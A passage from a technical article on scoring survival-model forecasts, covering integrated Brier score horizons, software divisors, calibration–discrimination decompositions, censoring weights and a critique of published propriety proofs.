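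Graf and colleagues allowed for such choices in 1999 by writing the integral with a weighting function W(t). With W(t) = t/τ, every month counts equally. *No Excess Mortality up to 10 Years*, a breast cancer study, used this version with a horizon of ten years to select simulated patients whose survival matched that of a real cohort. The other weighting function is

W(t) = (1 − S(t)) / (1 − S(τ))

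where S is the survival curve of the whole group. It weights each period by its share of the deaths up to the horizon. In the example, half of the deaths between months 1 and 60 happen before month 6 and a sixth after month 30. Weighting by deaths makes the late errors of the previous section even cheaper if few patients are left to die.

Weights can also favour the tails. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) lists several such weights for the CRPS. For the right tail, one multiplies the quantile loss at level α by α², and another weights each value z by the normal distribution function Φ(z), which rises from 0 to 1. Such mild weights would not help the five-year survivor much, because the error of 0.008 at year 6 would need a weight 39 times as large to count as much as a 5-point error in an ordinary year.

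As long as the weights do not depend on the forecast, the true distribution still has the best expected score. But researchers can choose weights that flatter a particular forecast. Taillardat and colleagues compared several forecasters using a CRPS that counts only values above a threshold. In one of their simulations, the ranking changed with the threshold. They warn that a forecaster who ignores all current information might be tempted to report only the highest thresholds, where that forecast scores better than a rival's.

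The score depends on the time grid because software calculates the Brier score at a finite number of dates. With yearly dates, the model that is wrong in months 1 to 6 gets the same score as the true distribution. Tang and colleagues used 100 dates. In many packages the user supplies the dates, so the score is not fully defined unless the paper reports them.

### How much does the horizon change in practice?

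A longer horizon can lower the IBS without any improvement in the forecasts. In the example of A and B, every event has happened by time 1, so all the curves agree from then on. Extending the horizon to 2 halves the scores, to 0.100 for both A and B and to 0.083 for the true curve.

Researchers set the horizon in different ways. survival-org's *Benchmark results analysis* (2024), which tested two versions of the score on 26 real datasets, integrated up to the time by which 80% of the events in the training data had happened. Tang and colleagues tried three horizons. The models in their 2020 comparison are now history, but few studies show so directly what the choice does. They stopped the integral when the estimated probability of remaining uncensored had fallen to 0.4, to 0.2, or almost to zero. (Censoring weights become unstable at late times.) These are three of their six models on MIMIC,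 a dataset of 35,304 intensive-care patients:

| Model | Almost zero (longest horizon) | 0.2 | 0.4 (shortest horizon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODEN | 0.100 | 0.126 | 0.118 |
| DeepHit | 0.102 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| Cox | 0.105 | 0.132 | 0.124 |

DeepHit does better than the Cox model at the two longer horizons and worse at the shortest. This reversal is weak evidence, because the standard errors at the shortest horizon are 0.007 for Cox and 0.009 for DeepHit. In two smaller datasets, one of seriously ill hospital patients and one of breast cancer patients, these three models rank in the same order at all three horizons.

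Changing the horizon affected the level of the score more than the ranking of the models. On the intensive-care data, moving from the longest horizon to the middle one raised SODEN's score by 0.026, while the best and worst of the six models differed by only 0.005 at the longest horizon. A difference between IBS values from two papers with different horizons may therefore reflect the horizons rather than the models.

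### Software that divides by different numbers

Packages also differ in how they average the Brier score over time. The R package yardstick, documented in Hvitfeldt's *Integrated Brier score for right censored data*, divides the area under the Brier score between the user's first and last dates by the last date, while the Python library hazardous divides it by the length of the interval. The results agree when the dates start at 0. But if they run from year 1 to year 5, yardstick divides an area that covers four years by five, so a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.20 instead of 0.25, as if its errors in the first year had been zero.

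The formula in scikit-survival's *sksurv.metrics.integrated_brier_score* uses the weight t/t_max, which would mean dividing by the last date, as yardstick does. But Kim and colleagues describe the library as dividing by the length of the range, and the example in the documentation supports them. It gives a Cox model on the German breast cancer data an IBS of 0.182 from year 1 to year 5. If the library had divided by five years, the average Brier score over those four years would have to be 0.227, not far from the 0.25 of a constant 0.5 prediction and well above the 0.189 in the library's guide. Under yardstick's rule, the 0.182 would become 0.145.

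The divisor is the same for every model in a comparison, so it cannot change their ranking or their percentage improvement over Kaplan–Meier. It does affect raw scores and comparisons with the fixed reference of 0.25.

### When a brief or remote error should count for little

Many users want a score that penalizes near misses only lightly. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) uses the CRPS rather than the log score for economic forecasts because the CRPS rewards forecasts close to the outcome and is less sensitive to outliers. In survival analysis, predicting a death two weeks too late is a small error for most purposes, and a heavy penalty for it would be hard to defend.

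A simple decision problem makes this argument precise. Imagine a contract that pays 1 if a patient is alive at time t, on sale today at a price c. It is worth buying if c is below the true survival probability S₀. A buyer who relies on the forecast S makes the wrong choice only if c lies between S and S₀, and then loses |c − S₀| on average. If all prices from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average loss is

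½ (S − S₀)²

The excess IBS is therefore twice the average loss over all prices and dates. A 5-point error misleads only the one buyer in twenty whose price falls inside the gap, and that buyer loses 2.5 points on average. An error that lasts one month affects only that month's contracts.

The IBS weights errors correctly for someone who decides today, cares equally about every date and faces every price equally often. A surgeon who needs the risk for the first month cares more about that month than about later dates. The five-year survivor decides later, with a forecast of 90% instead of 50%, and the error then misleads 40% of buyers. Prices are also unevenly spread in practice. A contract on the six-year survival of those patients would probably sell for about 1% or 2%, and the gap between 0.010 and 0.018 lies in that range.

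Machete concludes that the choice of score should depend on which errors do the most harm, and recommends different rules for inflation and drought. Underestimating the risk of a drought can leave a region short of water, while exaggerating the risk of extreme inflation can cause panic buying. Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models*, also argue that the right measure depends on the task. They consider the C-index useful for allocating livers to the patients at greatest risk, but prefer the average absolute error for predicting the time of death. The Brier score at a single date is more informative than its average over all dates when a decision depends on that date, and the conditional score is more suitable when the decision concerns people who have already survived for some years.

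## How can a calibrated but uninformative model tie with an informative but miscalibrated one?

At any given time, a survival model can have poor calibration, poor discrimination or both. The Brier score adds the penalties for the two, and the IBS averages the total over time. A calibrated model that discriminates poorly can therefore get the same IBS as a miscalibrated model that discriminates well.

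### Splitting the score at one date

Suppose a model uses only a few different probabilities at time t. It gives the probability pₖ to nₖ of the N patients, and a share oₖ of them survive past t. By the same algebra as for the excess score, with observed shares in place of true probabilities, the average squared error of these nₖ patients is

(pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ)

Averaging over all patients gives

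BS(t) = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² + (1/N) Σₖ nₖoₖ(1 − oₖ)

The calibration term is zero if the predicted and observed shares of survivors agree. The refinement term is smallest when patients with the same prediction all survive or all die. If a model gives ten patients a 70% chance of survival and five survive, the calibration term is 0.04 and the refinement term is 0.25, so their average score is 0.29.

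Haider and colleagues credit this split to Sanders and Murphy, and its reading in terms of calibration and refinement to DeGroot and Fienberg. (Their printed formula pairs the share who died with the predicted probability of survival, but both have to refer to the same outcome.)

Murphy's 1973 version also breaks up the refinement term. If ō is the share of all patients who survive past t, then

BS(t) = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

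Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, call these parts miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Discrimination is subtracted because more of it improves the score. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who gives everyone the probability ō, so with complete data it is the Kaplan–Meier score. Both formulas hold at every date, and averaging them over time splits the IBS in the same way.

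### Models C and D

Let time u run from 0 to 1. Half of the patients have the true survival curve 1 − 0.4u and the other half 1 − 0.8u, so 60% of the first group and 20% of the second are alive at the end.

Model C ignores the groups and predicts the average curve, 1 − 0.6u, for everyone. Model D distinguishes the groups but doubles each one's distance from the average, giving the curves 1 − 0.2u and 1 − u.

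| | Model C | Model D | True curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival to time 1, first group | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Predicted survival to time 1, second group | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Calibration term at time 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Refinement term at time 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Brier score at time 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Calibration term, averaged over time | 0 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Refinement term, averaged over time | 0.180 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
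| IBS | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.167 |

Model C is calibrated, because 40% of all patients do survive to time 1. Model D is wrong by 20 percentage points for every patient at that time, and a fifth of the second group survive although it predicted that none would. But Model D ranks the groups correctly. Its C-index is 0.62, the same as for the true curves, while Model C's is 0.5, the value for random guessing.

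Which model is more useful depends on the decision. Suppose a doctor offers a treatment to patients whose chance of surviving to time 1 is below some cut-off. With a cut-off of 30%, Model D leads to the right choice for everyone, but Model C leaves the second group untreated. With a cut-off of 10%, Model C leads to the right choice for everyone, but Model D leads the doctor to treat the second group needlessly. Model C leads to the wrong choice for one group at any cut-off between 20% and 60%, and Model D does so below 20% and between 60% and 80%. Both models are therefore wrong over 40 percentage points of cut-offs, so they are equally good on average only for someone who might face any cut-off.

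Model D's fault is also easier to repair than Model C's. With enough outcome data, an analyst can see that 60% of the patients given an 80% chance of survival survive, as do 20% of those given a 0% chance. Replacing the predictions with the observed shares at every date turns Model D into the true forecast. A similar correction doesn't work for Model C, because its single curve contains no information about which group each patient belongs to.

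### Why the scores are equal

At every date, Models C and D are equally far from the truth, in opposite directions. The direction of an error does not affect the expected IBS, so any forecast S ties with its mirror image around the true curve S₀, which is 2S₀ − S, provided that this is a possible survival curve.

Now let m be the average of the true curves, and consider forecasts that multiply each patient's true distance from the average by a factor k:

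S = m + k(S₀ − m)

A model's predictions differ from the truth by (k − 1)(S₀ − m), so its excess score is (k − 1)²V, where V is the variance of the true survival probabilities between patients, averaged over time. The truth has k = 1 and no excess. Model C (k = 0) and Model D (k = 2) both have an excess of V, which is 0.0133 here. Any two values of k that add up to 2 tie in the same way, such as 0.5 and 1.5.

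Forecasts that are not mirror images can also tie. In Murphy's version, uncertainty is the same for all models, so two models tie whenever the difference in their miscalibration equals the difference in their discrimination. In particular, any model whose miscalibration equals its discrimination ties with the Kaplan–Meier curve.

A simulation by Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, contains a near tie of this kind. The lifetimes of 10,000 products are each the sum of three independent parts, which average three months, two months and one month. One forecaster knows the first part for each product and is right about the distribution of the rest. An optimist knows the first two parts but believes that the third averages three months instead of one. The table gives their mean CRPS in months, with two forecasters for comparison:

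| | CRPS up to 6 months | CRPS up to 12 months | Full CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows no parts, calibrated | 0.627 | 1.339 | 1.374 |
| Knows one part, calibrated | 0.440 | 0.920 | 0.949 |
| Knows two parts, optimistic | 0.380 | 0.943 | 1.001 |
| Knows two parts, calibrated | 0.232 | 0.479 | 0.495 |

The full scores of 0.949 and 1.001 are similar, but the two forecasters differ greatly in miscalibration and discrimination. The sum of the first two parts can be recovered from the optimist's forecasts, so recalibrating them would give the forecasts in the last row, which score 0.495. The optimist has a miscalibration of 1.001 − 0.495 = 0.506 and a discrimination of 1.374 − 0.495 = 0.879. The less informed forecaster has a miscalibration of 0 and a discrimination of 0.425. The optimist scores better than the less informed forecaster at a horizon of six months and worse at twelve.

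### Why a raw score is hard to read

The irreducible part of the IBS depends on the population. It is close to 0 if most survival probabilities are near 0 or 1, and close to 0.25 if they are near 0.5.

Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, shows that at a single date a miscalibrated model can have a lower, and therefore better, Brier score than a perfect model of a different outcome. In separate simulations, 7% of people have osteoporosis and 26% smoke. A model that exaggerates every osteoporosis risk by 10 percentage points has a median Brier score of 0.064, while a perfect model of smoking scores 0.168. Comparing only populations with the same event rate does not solve the problem. In a population with an average risk of 50% and individual risks spread evenly from 0% to 100%, forecasts with random errors of up to 20 percentage points score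 0.179. Perfect forecasts score 0.200 in another population with the same average risk, because individual risks there are closer to 50%.

Another misconception on Hoessly's list is that a low Brier score indicates good calibration. The evidence is a simulation in which individual risks are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. One set of forecasts is always 10 percentage points too high. In the other, each forecast is equally likely to be 10 percentage points too high or too low. Both sets have a median score of 0.176, compared with 0.166 for the true risks.

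The two faults again produce the same score. A constant error of 10 points leaves the ranking almost intact, so the loss is nearly all miscalibration. With the coin toss, people who receive a forecast of 50% have a true risk of either 40% or 60%, in equal numbers, and half of them have the event, so the forecast is calibrated. The same is true of every forecast between 10% and 90%, and the higher score comes from giving the same forecast to people with different risks.

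### Scaling against Kaplan–Meier

The most common remedy is to report the improvement over the Kaplan–Meier curve, the group's average survival curve, as 1 − IBS/IBS_KM. A model scores 0 if it does only as well as that curve and below 0 if it does worse. Statisticians call the single-date version the index of prediction accuracy or the scaled Brier score, and also describe it as explained variation, by analogy with R² in regression.

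The scaled score still combines the two faults. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) writes the index as

(discrimination − miscalibration) / uncertainty

Models C and D both score 0. In the German breast cancer data from the first section, the Cox model's 0.028 improvement over Kaplan–Meier could come from a discrimination of 0.028 and perfect calibration, or from a discrimination of 0.050 and a miscalibration of 0.022.

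The highest possible score also varies. In the example of C and D, the true curves improve on Kaplan–Meier by only 7.4%. By Hoessly's figures, perfect forecasts have a scaled score of about 33% when risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 17% for osteoporosis, 13% for smoking and 9% when risks cluster around 50%. A score of 10% may therefore be close to the maximum in one population and far below it in another. The analyst does not know the maximum because nobody observes the true risks.

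Faruk's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of Predictive Performance for Non-Linear Survival Models* (2024), subtracts the Kaplan–Meier score instead of dividing by it. This helped with a breast cancer dataset on which a neural network's raw IBS was close to zero. Graf and colleagues had described scores between 0 and 0.1 as very accurate, but the Kaplan–Meier curve scored about as well on these data. Faruk concludes that the network performed poorly.

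The comparison shows that the network's low score doesn't make it excellent, but whether the network was poor is less clear. Hoessly warns against treating a score near that of the average forecast as proof that a model is useless, because even forecasts of each patient's true risk can score about the same if all patients have similar risks. The true risks can also score worse than the sample average by chance, as they did in 6% of samples of 300 people with risks between 0 and 20%.

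### Normalised and centred scores

Faruk also proposes scores whose target is the same in every population. If a predicted probability S is correct, the squared error is S(1 − S) on average. The normalised score divides each squared error by this amount, so a correct model should average 1. The centred score subtracts it, so a correct model should average 0. (A third version, normalised and centred, is the normalised score minus 1 and adds no information.)

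Here are the expected values for the two models, with a constant forecast of 0.5 for comparison:

| | Model C | Model D | True curves | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBS | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| Improvement over Kaplan–Meier | 0% | 0% | 7.4% | −39% |
| Normalised score (target 1) | 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| Centred score (target 0) | 0 | 0.053 | 0 | 0 |

The new scores separate C from D and set a target that does not depend on the true risks. But they do not distinguish Model C from the truth, and they even give a perfect score to the constant forecast of 0.5, because its squared error is always 0.25, the amount that the formulas divide by or subtract.

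If the true probability is S₀ and the forecast is S, the expected centred score at one date is (S₀ − S)(1 − 2S). This is positive when the forecast is too extreme and negative when it lies between S₀ and 0.5, so opposite errors can cancel. Neither score is proper, because forecasts other than the true probability can reach the target.

Faruk also acknowledges that the centred scores of good models are all so close to zero that they are hard to compare, and that the normalised score has no upper limit. The normalised score becomes huge if a model predicts a probability close to 0 or 1 and is wrong, which is why Model D's is infinite. Faruk shows that leaving out such extreme predictions biases the estimate. Both scores are best used as rough checks for overconfidence, alongside a separate measure of discrimination.

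### Measuring the parts

Reporting miscalibration and discrimination themselves would be more direct, but the formula at the start of this section works only when many patients have exactly the same prediction, and most survival models give every patient a different one. Anna, Ben and Carl had predicted probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8 for year 2. No two of them share a prediction, so every oₖ is 0 or 1 and the refinement term is zero. The whole Brier score of 0.127 then counts as miscalibration.

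One solution is to put patients with similar predictions into bins, but the result depends on how the bins are chosen. Isotonic regression avoids that choice. It replaces the predictions with the probabilities that best fit the outcomes without reversing the model's ranking. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines miscalibration as the difference between the scores before and after such a recalibration.

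Suppose four patients have predicted survival probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and only the second and fourth survive. The outcomes of the middle two are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression pools them and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The Brier score is 0.20 before recalibration and 0.125 after it, and a forecast of 0.5 for everyone scores 0.25. Miscalibration is therefore 0.20 − 0.125 = 0.075, and discrimination is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. Four patients are too few for these numbers to mean much. The recalibrated probabilities are also fitted to the same outcomes they are scored on, so even forecasts that match the true probabilities will usually show some miscalibration.

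### Whole curves instead of single dates

An analyst can split the Brier score at each date into calibration and discrimination parts and add up each part across dates, but this is open to the same complaint as the score itself, that it treats a curve as a set of points. Suppose a model gives one type of patient survival probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 after one and two years, and another, equally common type 0.7 and 0.5. The first-year figures are correct, but the true two-year figures are 0.6 and 0.4. At year 2 everyone has a prediction of 50%, and half of them survive, so the split finds no miscalibration at either date. Yet 60% of the patients with the first curve survive two years, not the predicted 50%. This error raises the total score, but in the split it counts as a lack of discrimination.

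Arnold and colleagues repeat an earlier judgement that such a split is "unsatisfactory" and compare it with several alternatives for the CRPS. The Candille–Talagrand decomposition groups forecasts only if their entire distributions are identical. It would detect the error in the example, but it attributes the entire score to miscalibration if every patient has a different curve. The Hersbach decomposition, designed for weather forecasts that consist of a set of simulations, can give a negative value for discrimination.

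Their own proposal extends isotonic regression to whole distributions. If one patient's predicted curve is nowhere below another's, the same must hold after recalibration. Among all sets of curves that respect this order, the method picks the one with the best CRPS. The miscalibration and discrimination terms therefore cannot be negative, and there are no bins to choose.

The amounts depend heavily on the method. These are the results for one-day forecasts of rainfall at Frankfurt, which had a CRPS of 0.75 mm and an uncertainty of 1.21 mm:

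| Decomposition | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Hersbach (modified) | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Brier score at each threshold | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Quantile loss at each level | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Isotonic, whole distributions | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Candille–Talagrand | 0.75 | 1.21 |

A published miscalibration figure is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the method.

The isotonic method best suits survival models whose curves never cross, such as the Cox model, because every pair of patients then has a clear order. When many curves cross, few pairs are comparable, and the result moves towards the useless last row of the table. Arnold and colleagues suggest comparing the curves only over a limited range, since many cross far out in the tail. The IBS horizon already sets such a limit.

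### Does any decomposition work with censored data?

If every patient is followed until the same date and nobody drops out earlier, each patient's status is known at every time up to the horizon. The methods above then apply once the analyst cuts off both the forecasts and the outcomes at the horizon. Taggart and colleagues show that the CRPS remains proper in this setting. Their "Brier score decomposition" is a plot of the Brier score against time and does not separate calibration from discrimination.

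Random dropout is harder to handle, and no decomposition for it seems to be in common use. To check calibration at one date, Haider and colleagues sort patients into bins by predicted probability and estimate the survival in each bin with a Kaplan–Meier curve. An analyst can substitute these estimates for oₖ in the calibration term, but the two terms then need not add up to the weighted Brier score.

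The analyst can get a split that adds up at each date by running the isotonic regression with the same censoring weights as the Brier score. The recalibrated forecast then has the lowest weighted score of any forecast that never reverses the model's ranking. The model's own forecast and a single probability for everyone both meet that condition, so neither can score better than the recalibrated forecast, and miscalibration and discrimination are never negative. An error in the censoring weights will still distort both parts as well as the total.

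A recalibrated survival curve could rise over time, because the censoring weights change from one date to the next. One of the recalibration methods of Jain and colleagues avoids this by giving each patient a single weight for all dates, but it uses only patients whose event was observed. Their other method estimates a survival probability for every patient at every date, including those who dropped out, and then fits the closest set of curves that fall over time and keep the model's ranking. Jonkers and colleagues supply a CRPS for randomly censored data. Scoring the original, recalibrated and Kaplan–Meier curves with it would give all three parts, but they might not all be positive, because the recalibration does not minimise that score.

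### The case for a single sum

Haider and colleagues recommend the Brier score to anyone who needs a model with both good calibration and good discrimination. The argument for adding the two is that it is easy to achieve one without the other. A developer who looks only at calibration can give everyone the Kaplan–Meier curve, and one who looks only at the C-index has no reason to correct Model D. The true curves get a better IBS than either of these models.

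Trade-offs between calibration and discrimination are common in practice. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) reports that many earlier studies found that better calibration tends to reduce discrimination in survival models, and proposes a correction meant to avoid the loss. Faruk also found that the two can move in opposite directions, depending on the model and the data. In the rainfall study of Arnold and colleagues, the more rigid statistical corrections of the weather forecasts discriminated better and the more flexible ones were better calibrated. Somebody has to decide whether a change that improves one and harms the other is worthwhile, and using the Brier score to decide means weighting the two equally.

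The separate terms can also jump when the forecast barely changes. Suppose Model C gave the first group a 40.2% chance of surviving to time 1 and the second group 39.8%, instead of 40% for all. The predictions would now rank the two groups correctly. Discrimination at time 1 would rise from 0 to 0.04, as high as for the true curves, and miscalibration would rise from 0 to 0.039. By these terms, an uninformative, calibrated model would have become an informative, miscalibrated one, even though the predictions changed too little for a doctor to notice. The Brier score would fall only from 0.240 to 0.239.

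The analyst can still show the score's components separately. Arnold and colleagues plot miscalibration against discrimination, with one point for each model and parallel lines connecting equal total scores. Models C and D would lie on the same line, with C at the origin and D farther out on both axes.

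## Does the score still reward the true distribution when some outcomes are censored?

With complete data, the true survival curve has the best expected IBS. When some patients drop out, the score needs censoring weights. The true curve still has the best expected score if the weights are right, dropout is unrelated to the time of death, and some patients remain under observation until the horizon. Several papers dispute this or propose other scores for censored data.

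### The expected value of the weighted score

Let S₀(t) be a patient's true probability of surviving beyond t, f₀(t) the matching density, and G(t) the true probability of remaining uncensored beyond t. Suppose the times of death and dropout are independent.

A death at time u appears in the data only if the patient has not dropped out by then, which has probability G(u). The weight for that death is 1/G(u), so the two cancel. Observed deaths up to t therefore add, in expectation,

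S(t)² ∫₀ᵗ f₀(u) · G(u) · [1/G(u)] du = S(t)² · (1 − S₀(t))

A patient is alive and still under observation at t with probability S₀(t) · G(t), and has the weight 1/G(t). These patients add

(1 − S(t))² · S₀(t)

The sum is S₀(1 − S₀) + (S − S₀)², the same as for complete data. At each date up to the horizon, it is lowest when S = S₀, so the weighted IBS is strictly proper up to that point.

The cancellation can be illustrated with 1,000 patients who all have Anna's survival probabilities, 0.8 after one year and 0.5 after two. In the first year, 200 die. Half of the 800 survivors then leave the study, so G falls from 1 to 0.5. In the second year, 150 of the remaining 400 die and 250 survive. Each of these 400 patients has a weight of 1/G = 2, so the weighted totals are 200 + 300 = 500 deaths and 500 survivors, the same as if nobody had left.

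Others reached this result earlier, under different conditions. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) report in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* that Graf and colleagues called the score proper only for complete data and gave no proof. According to Jonkers and colleagues, Gerds and Schumacher showed in 2006 that the weighted score converges to the right value if the analyst models dropout correctly, even when dropout depends on patients' characteristics. Rindt and colleagues (2022) considered a single G for everyone and, according to Zobolas and colleagues, found the score proper only if dropout is independent of both the time of death and patients' characteristics.

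### When some kinds of patients drop out more

The usual Kaplan–Meier estimate gives every patient the same G. Suppose again that everybody has Anna's survival probabilities. Half the patients live near the hospital and never drop out. The other half live far away, and 60% of those still alive at one year drop out then. The true G in the second year is 1 for the nearby patients and 0.4 for the distant ones, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 0.7 for both.

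At year 2, the weighted data contain 629 deaths and 714 survivors for every 1,000 nearby patients, and 371 deaths and 286 survivors for every 1,000 distant patients. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 53% survival for nearby patients and 43% for distant ones, although the true probability is 50% for both. Its expected Brier score is 0.248, compared with 0.250 for the true probabilities.

In this example, the time of death is independent of dropout, so independence alone does not ensure that the true distribution gets the best score when individual forecasts are scored. Rindt and colleagues also found a wrong distribution that scored better than the true one in simulations where dropout depended on individuals' characteristics.

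Estimating G separately for the two groups removes the error. But with dozens of characteristics, the analyst needs a regression model for dropout, and that model may be wrong too. Zobolas and colleagues list many benchmark studies that allow dropout to depend on characteristics but still use a single Kaplan–Meier curve for the weights. The error in the example is small because both groups have the same true survival and the dropout happens all at once. It can be much larger in other cases, such as administrative censoring.

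### Dropout that predicts death, and weights that explode

No weights can correct the score if patients leave because they are about to die. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 patients leave after the first year, and 250 of them would have died in the second year while 150 would have survived it. Of the 400 who stay, 50 die and 350 survive. Counting each of these twice and adding the 200 who died in the first year gives 300 deaths and 700 survivors, so a forecast of 70% survival gets the best score, although the true figure is 50%.

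A study with independent dropout and a true two-year survival of 70% would produce the same data, so nobody can use the records to tell the two cases apart, whatever score they choose. According to guidelines that Zobolas and colleagues cite, researchers should document why each person's follow-up ended, and those reasons are the only real evidence of which case holds.

Late dates cause a different problem. If G is 0.02 and half of 1,000 patients survive past t, about ten survivors remain under observation, each with a weight of 50. The expected score is still right, but the actual score depends heavily on how well the forecasts fit those ten people. Tang and colleagues stop the integral while G is still 0.2 or 0.4, which limits the weights to 5 or 2.5.

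Once G, the probability of remaining uncensored, reaches zero, the score no longer rewards the true distribution. The data at that date include deaths but no known survivors, so predicting that everyone has died gets the best score.

### A proof with a sign error

In an earlier version of their paper, Zobolas and colleagues claimed to prove that the weighted IBS is improper even under independent censoring. Their counterexample uses a constant hazard of 2 for both death and dropout, with a horizon of 1, and compares the true distribution with a forecast with a hazard of 3. They calculated an expected score of −0.088 for the true distribution and −0.184 for the wrong forecast, which would make the wrong forecast better.

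Neither number is possible, because the score is an average of squares. If b is the forecast's hazard, the proof gives the contribution of patients still under observation as

−b² / [(2 + b)(2 + 2b)]

The minus sign should be a plus. Some of the integrals in the proof also extend past the horizon. With both mistakes corrected, the true distribution scores 0.187 and the wrong forecast 0.201, as expected from the general calculation.

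The same version includes a replacement score, which counts only patients with a recorded death and divides each one's score by G at the time of death. The weights cancel as before, so this score is proper if the study can observe deaths at every possible time. Most studies end too early for that. If everyone has Anna's survival probabilities and the study closes after two years, 200 of 1,000 patients die in the first year and 300 in the second. The replacement score leaves out the other 500. Among the patients it counts, 60% survive the first year, so a forecast of 0.6 gets a better score than the true 0.8.

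### Do patients who outlive the study make the score improper?

The 2026 version of the paper reverses the verdict. Zobolas and colleagues now prove that the Brier score at a single date and the IBS are strictly proper under independent censoring, with one exception. Let ε be the probability that a patient never has the event and never drops out. They give the expected Brier score at t as

S²(1 − S₀) + (1 − S)² · (S₀ − ε/G)

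If ε is greater than zero, the forecast with the best expected score is lower than the true survival probability. They warn that this can happen in any study that ends while some patients are still event-free, even if the censoring distribution G is known exactly.

The exception arises because the proof sums scores only over patients who die or drop out at some finite time. It omits patients who do neither, although they are alive and under observation at t and should each contribute (1 − S)²/G. These patients make up a share ε of the total, so the missing amount is ε(1 − S)²/G, which is what the formula subtracts. Including them restores the score for complete data.

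Real datasets do include these patients, with the end of the study as their last follow-up. In the two-year study without dropout, 800 of 1,000 patients are alive after one year, and the Brier score at that date is lowest for a forecast of 0.8. Inserting the share who outlive the study, 0.5, for ε would give (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 instead. That would be the best forecast only if the analyst deleted everyone who outlived the study. (The paper's argument that the right-censored log score can be improper has the same gap.)

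### What the simulations found

Zobolas and colleagues also tested the scores by simulation. In each of 10,000 runs, they drew 1,000 combinations of a true survival curve, a dropout curve and an unrelated wrong forecast, all from the Weibull family, whose hazards can rise or fall over time. They counted a violation when the wrong forecasts scored significantly better than the true ones on average over a run. The table gives the share of runs with a violation when the weights used the true G. The late date is the 90th percentile of the recorded times, and the IBS covers the 5th to the 80th percentile.

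| Test patients per combination | IBS | Brier score at the late date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3% | 12.1% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 0.03% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Kaplan–Meier weights gave similar results. The violations were also small. In the ten-patient runs where the wrong forecasts scored better than the true distribution, their average advantage in IBS was 0.002.

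The violations must come from chance, which large weights make worse, or from the choice of dates, since the percentiles depend on the same patients' outcomes. The paper attributes the violations to the probability of surviving past the last recorded time, but every simulated patient eventually dies or drops out, so ε is zero, and the expected score at any fixed date favours the true distribution even with ten patients.

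In another simulation, follow-up ended for everyone at the time by which 80% of the events would have happened. Even with 10,000 patients, the Brier score at the late date favoured the wrong forecasts in 6.35% of runs. This is probably because the late date, the 90th percentile of the recorded times, is often the date follow-up ended. The formula counts patients as alive at t only if their record extends beyond t, so it counts no survivors on that date.

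Zobolas and colleagues consider earlier benchmarks based on the IBS largely trustworthy despite the score's theoretical weaknesses. They advise using at least 50 to 100 test patients and stopping the integral at about the 80th percentile of follow-up, which avoids the largest weights and the closing date.

### When the enrolment date reveals the censoring time

Administrative censoring occurs when a study closes on a fixed calendar date, ending follow-up for everyone still under observation. Patients who enrolled early can be followed for longer than those who enrolled late, so a model that has the enrolment date as an input also has information about each patient's maximum follow-up time.

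Suppose half the patients enrolled four years before the study closed and half enrolled two years before. Everyone has Anna's survival probabilities, including 0.3 after three years, and nobody drops out early. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of G falls to 0.5 after two years. At year 3, the weighted data look like this for every 1,000 patients in each group:

| | Early enrolment | Late enrolment |
|---|---|---|
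| Deaths in years 1 and 2, weight 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Deaths in year 3, weight 2 | 400 | 0 |
| Survivors past year 3, weight 2 | 600 | 0 |
| Best forecast of three-year survival | 40% | 0% |
| True three-year survival | 30% | 30% |

The two groups together contain 1,400 deaths and 600 survivors, so the best single forecast of three-year survival is 30%. But a model that uses the enrolment date can predict 40% for earlier patients and 0% for recent ones, and its expected score of 0.18 is better than the 0.21 for the true probabilities.

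Estimating G separately for each group doesn't help here, because the true G at year 3 is zero for late patients and the analyst cannot divide by zero.

Kvamme and Borgan's 2023 solution to this problem, as Zobolas and colleagues describe it, uses the known administrative censoring times directly, so it doesn't need an estimate of G. Jonkers and colleagues give an explicit score for known censoring times. It counts a patient's squared error only at dates before that patient's follow-up must end.

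The same rule has to apply to deaths. A late patient who dies in the first year is known to be dead at year 3, but the score must exclude that patient because it cannot include the late patients who are still alive then. Only early patients count at year 3, and the best forecast for them is the true 30%. This removes the incentive to predict 0% for late patients, but it also leaves their three-year forecasts untested.

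Kvamme and Borgan's method assumes that people are censored only because the study ends, and Zobolas and colleagues note that Kvamme and Borgan did not prove the method proper. Jonkers and colleagues prove that their own score is proper.

### Why leaving out the weights fails

Avati and colleagues' Survival-CRPS, published in 2020, tries to do without an estimate of G. If y is the recorded time and δ is 1 for a death and 0 for a dropout, the score is

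∫₀^y F(s)² ds + δ ∫_y^∞ (1 − F(s))² ds

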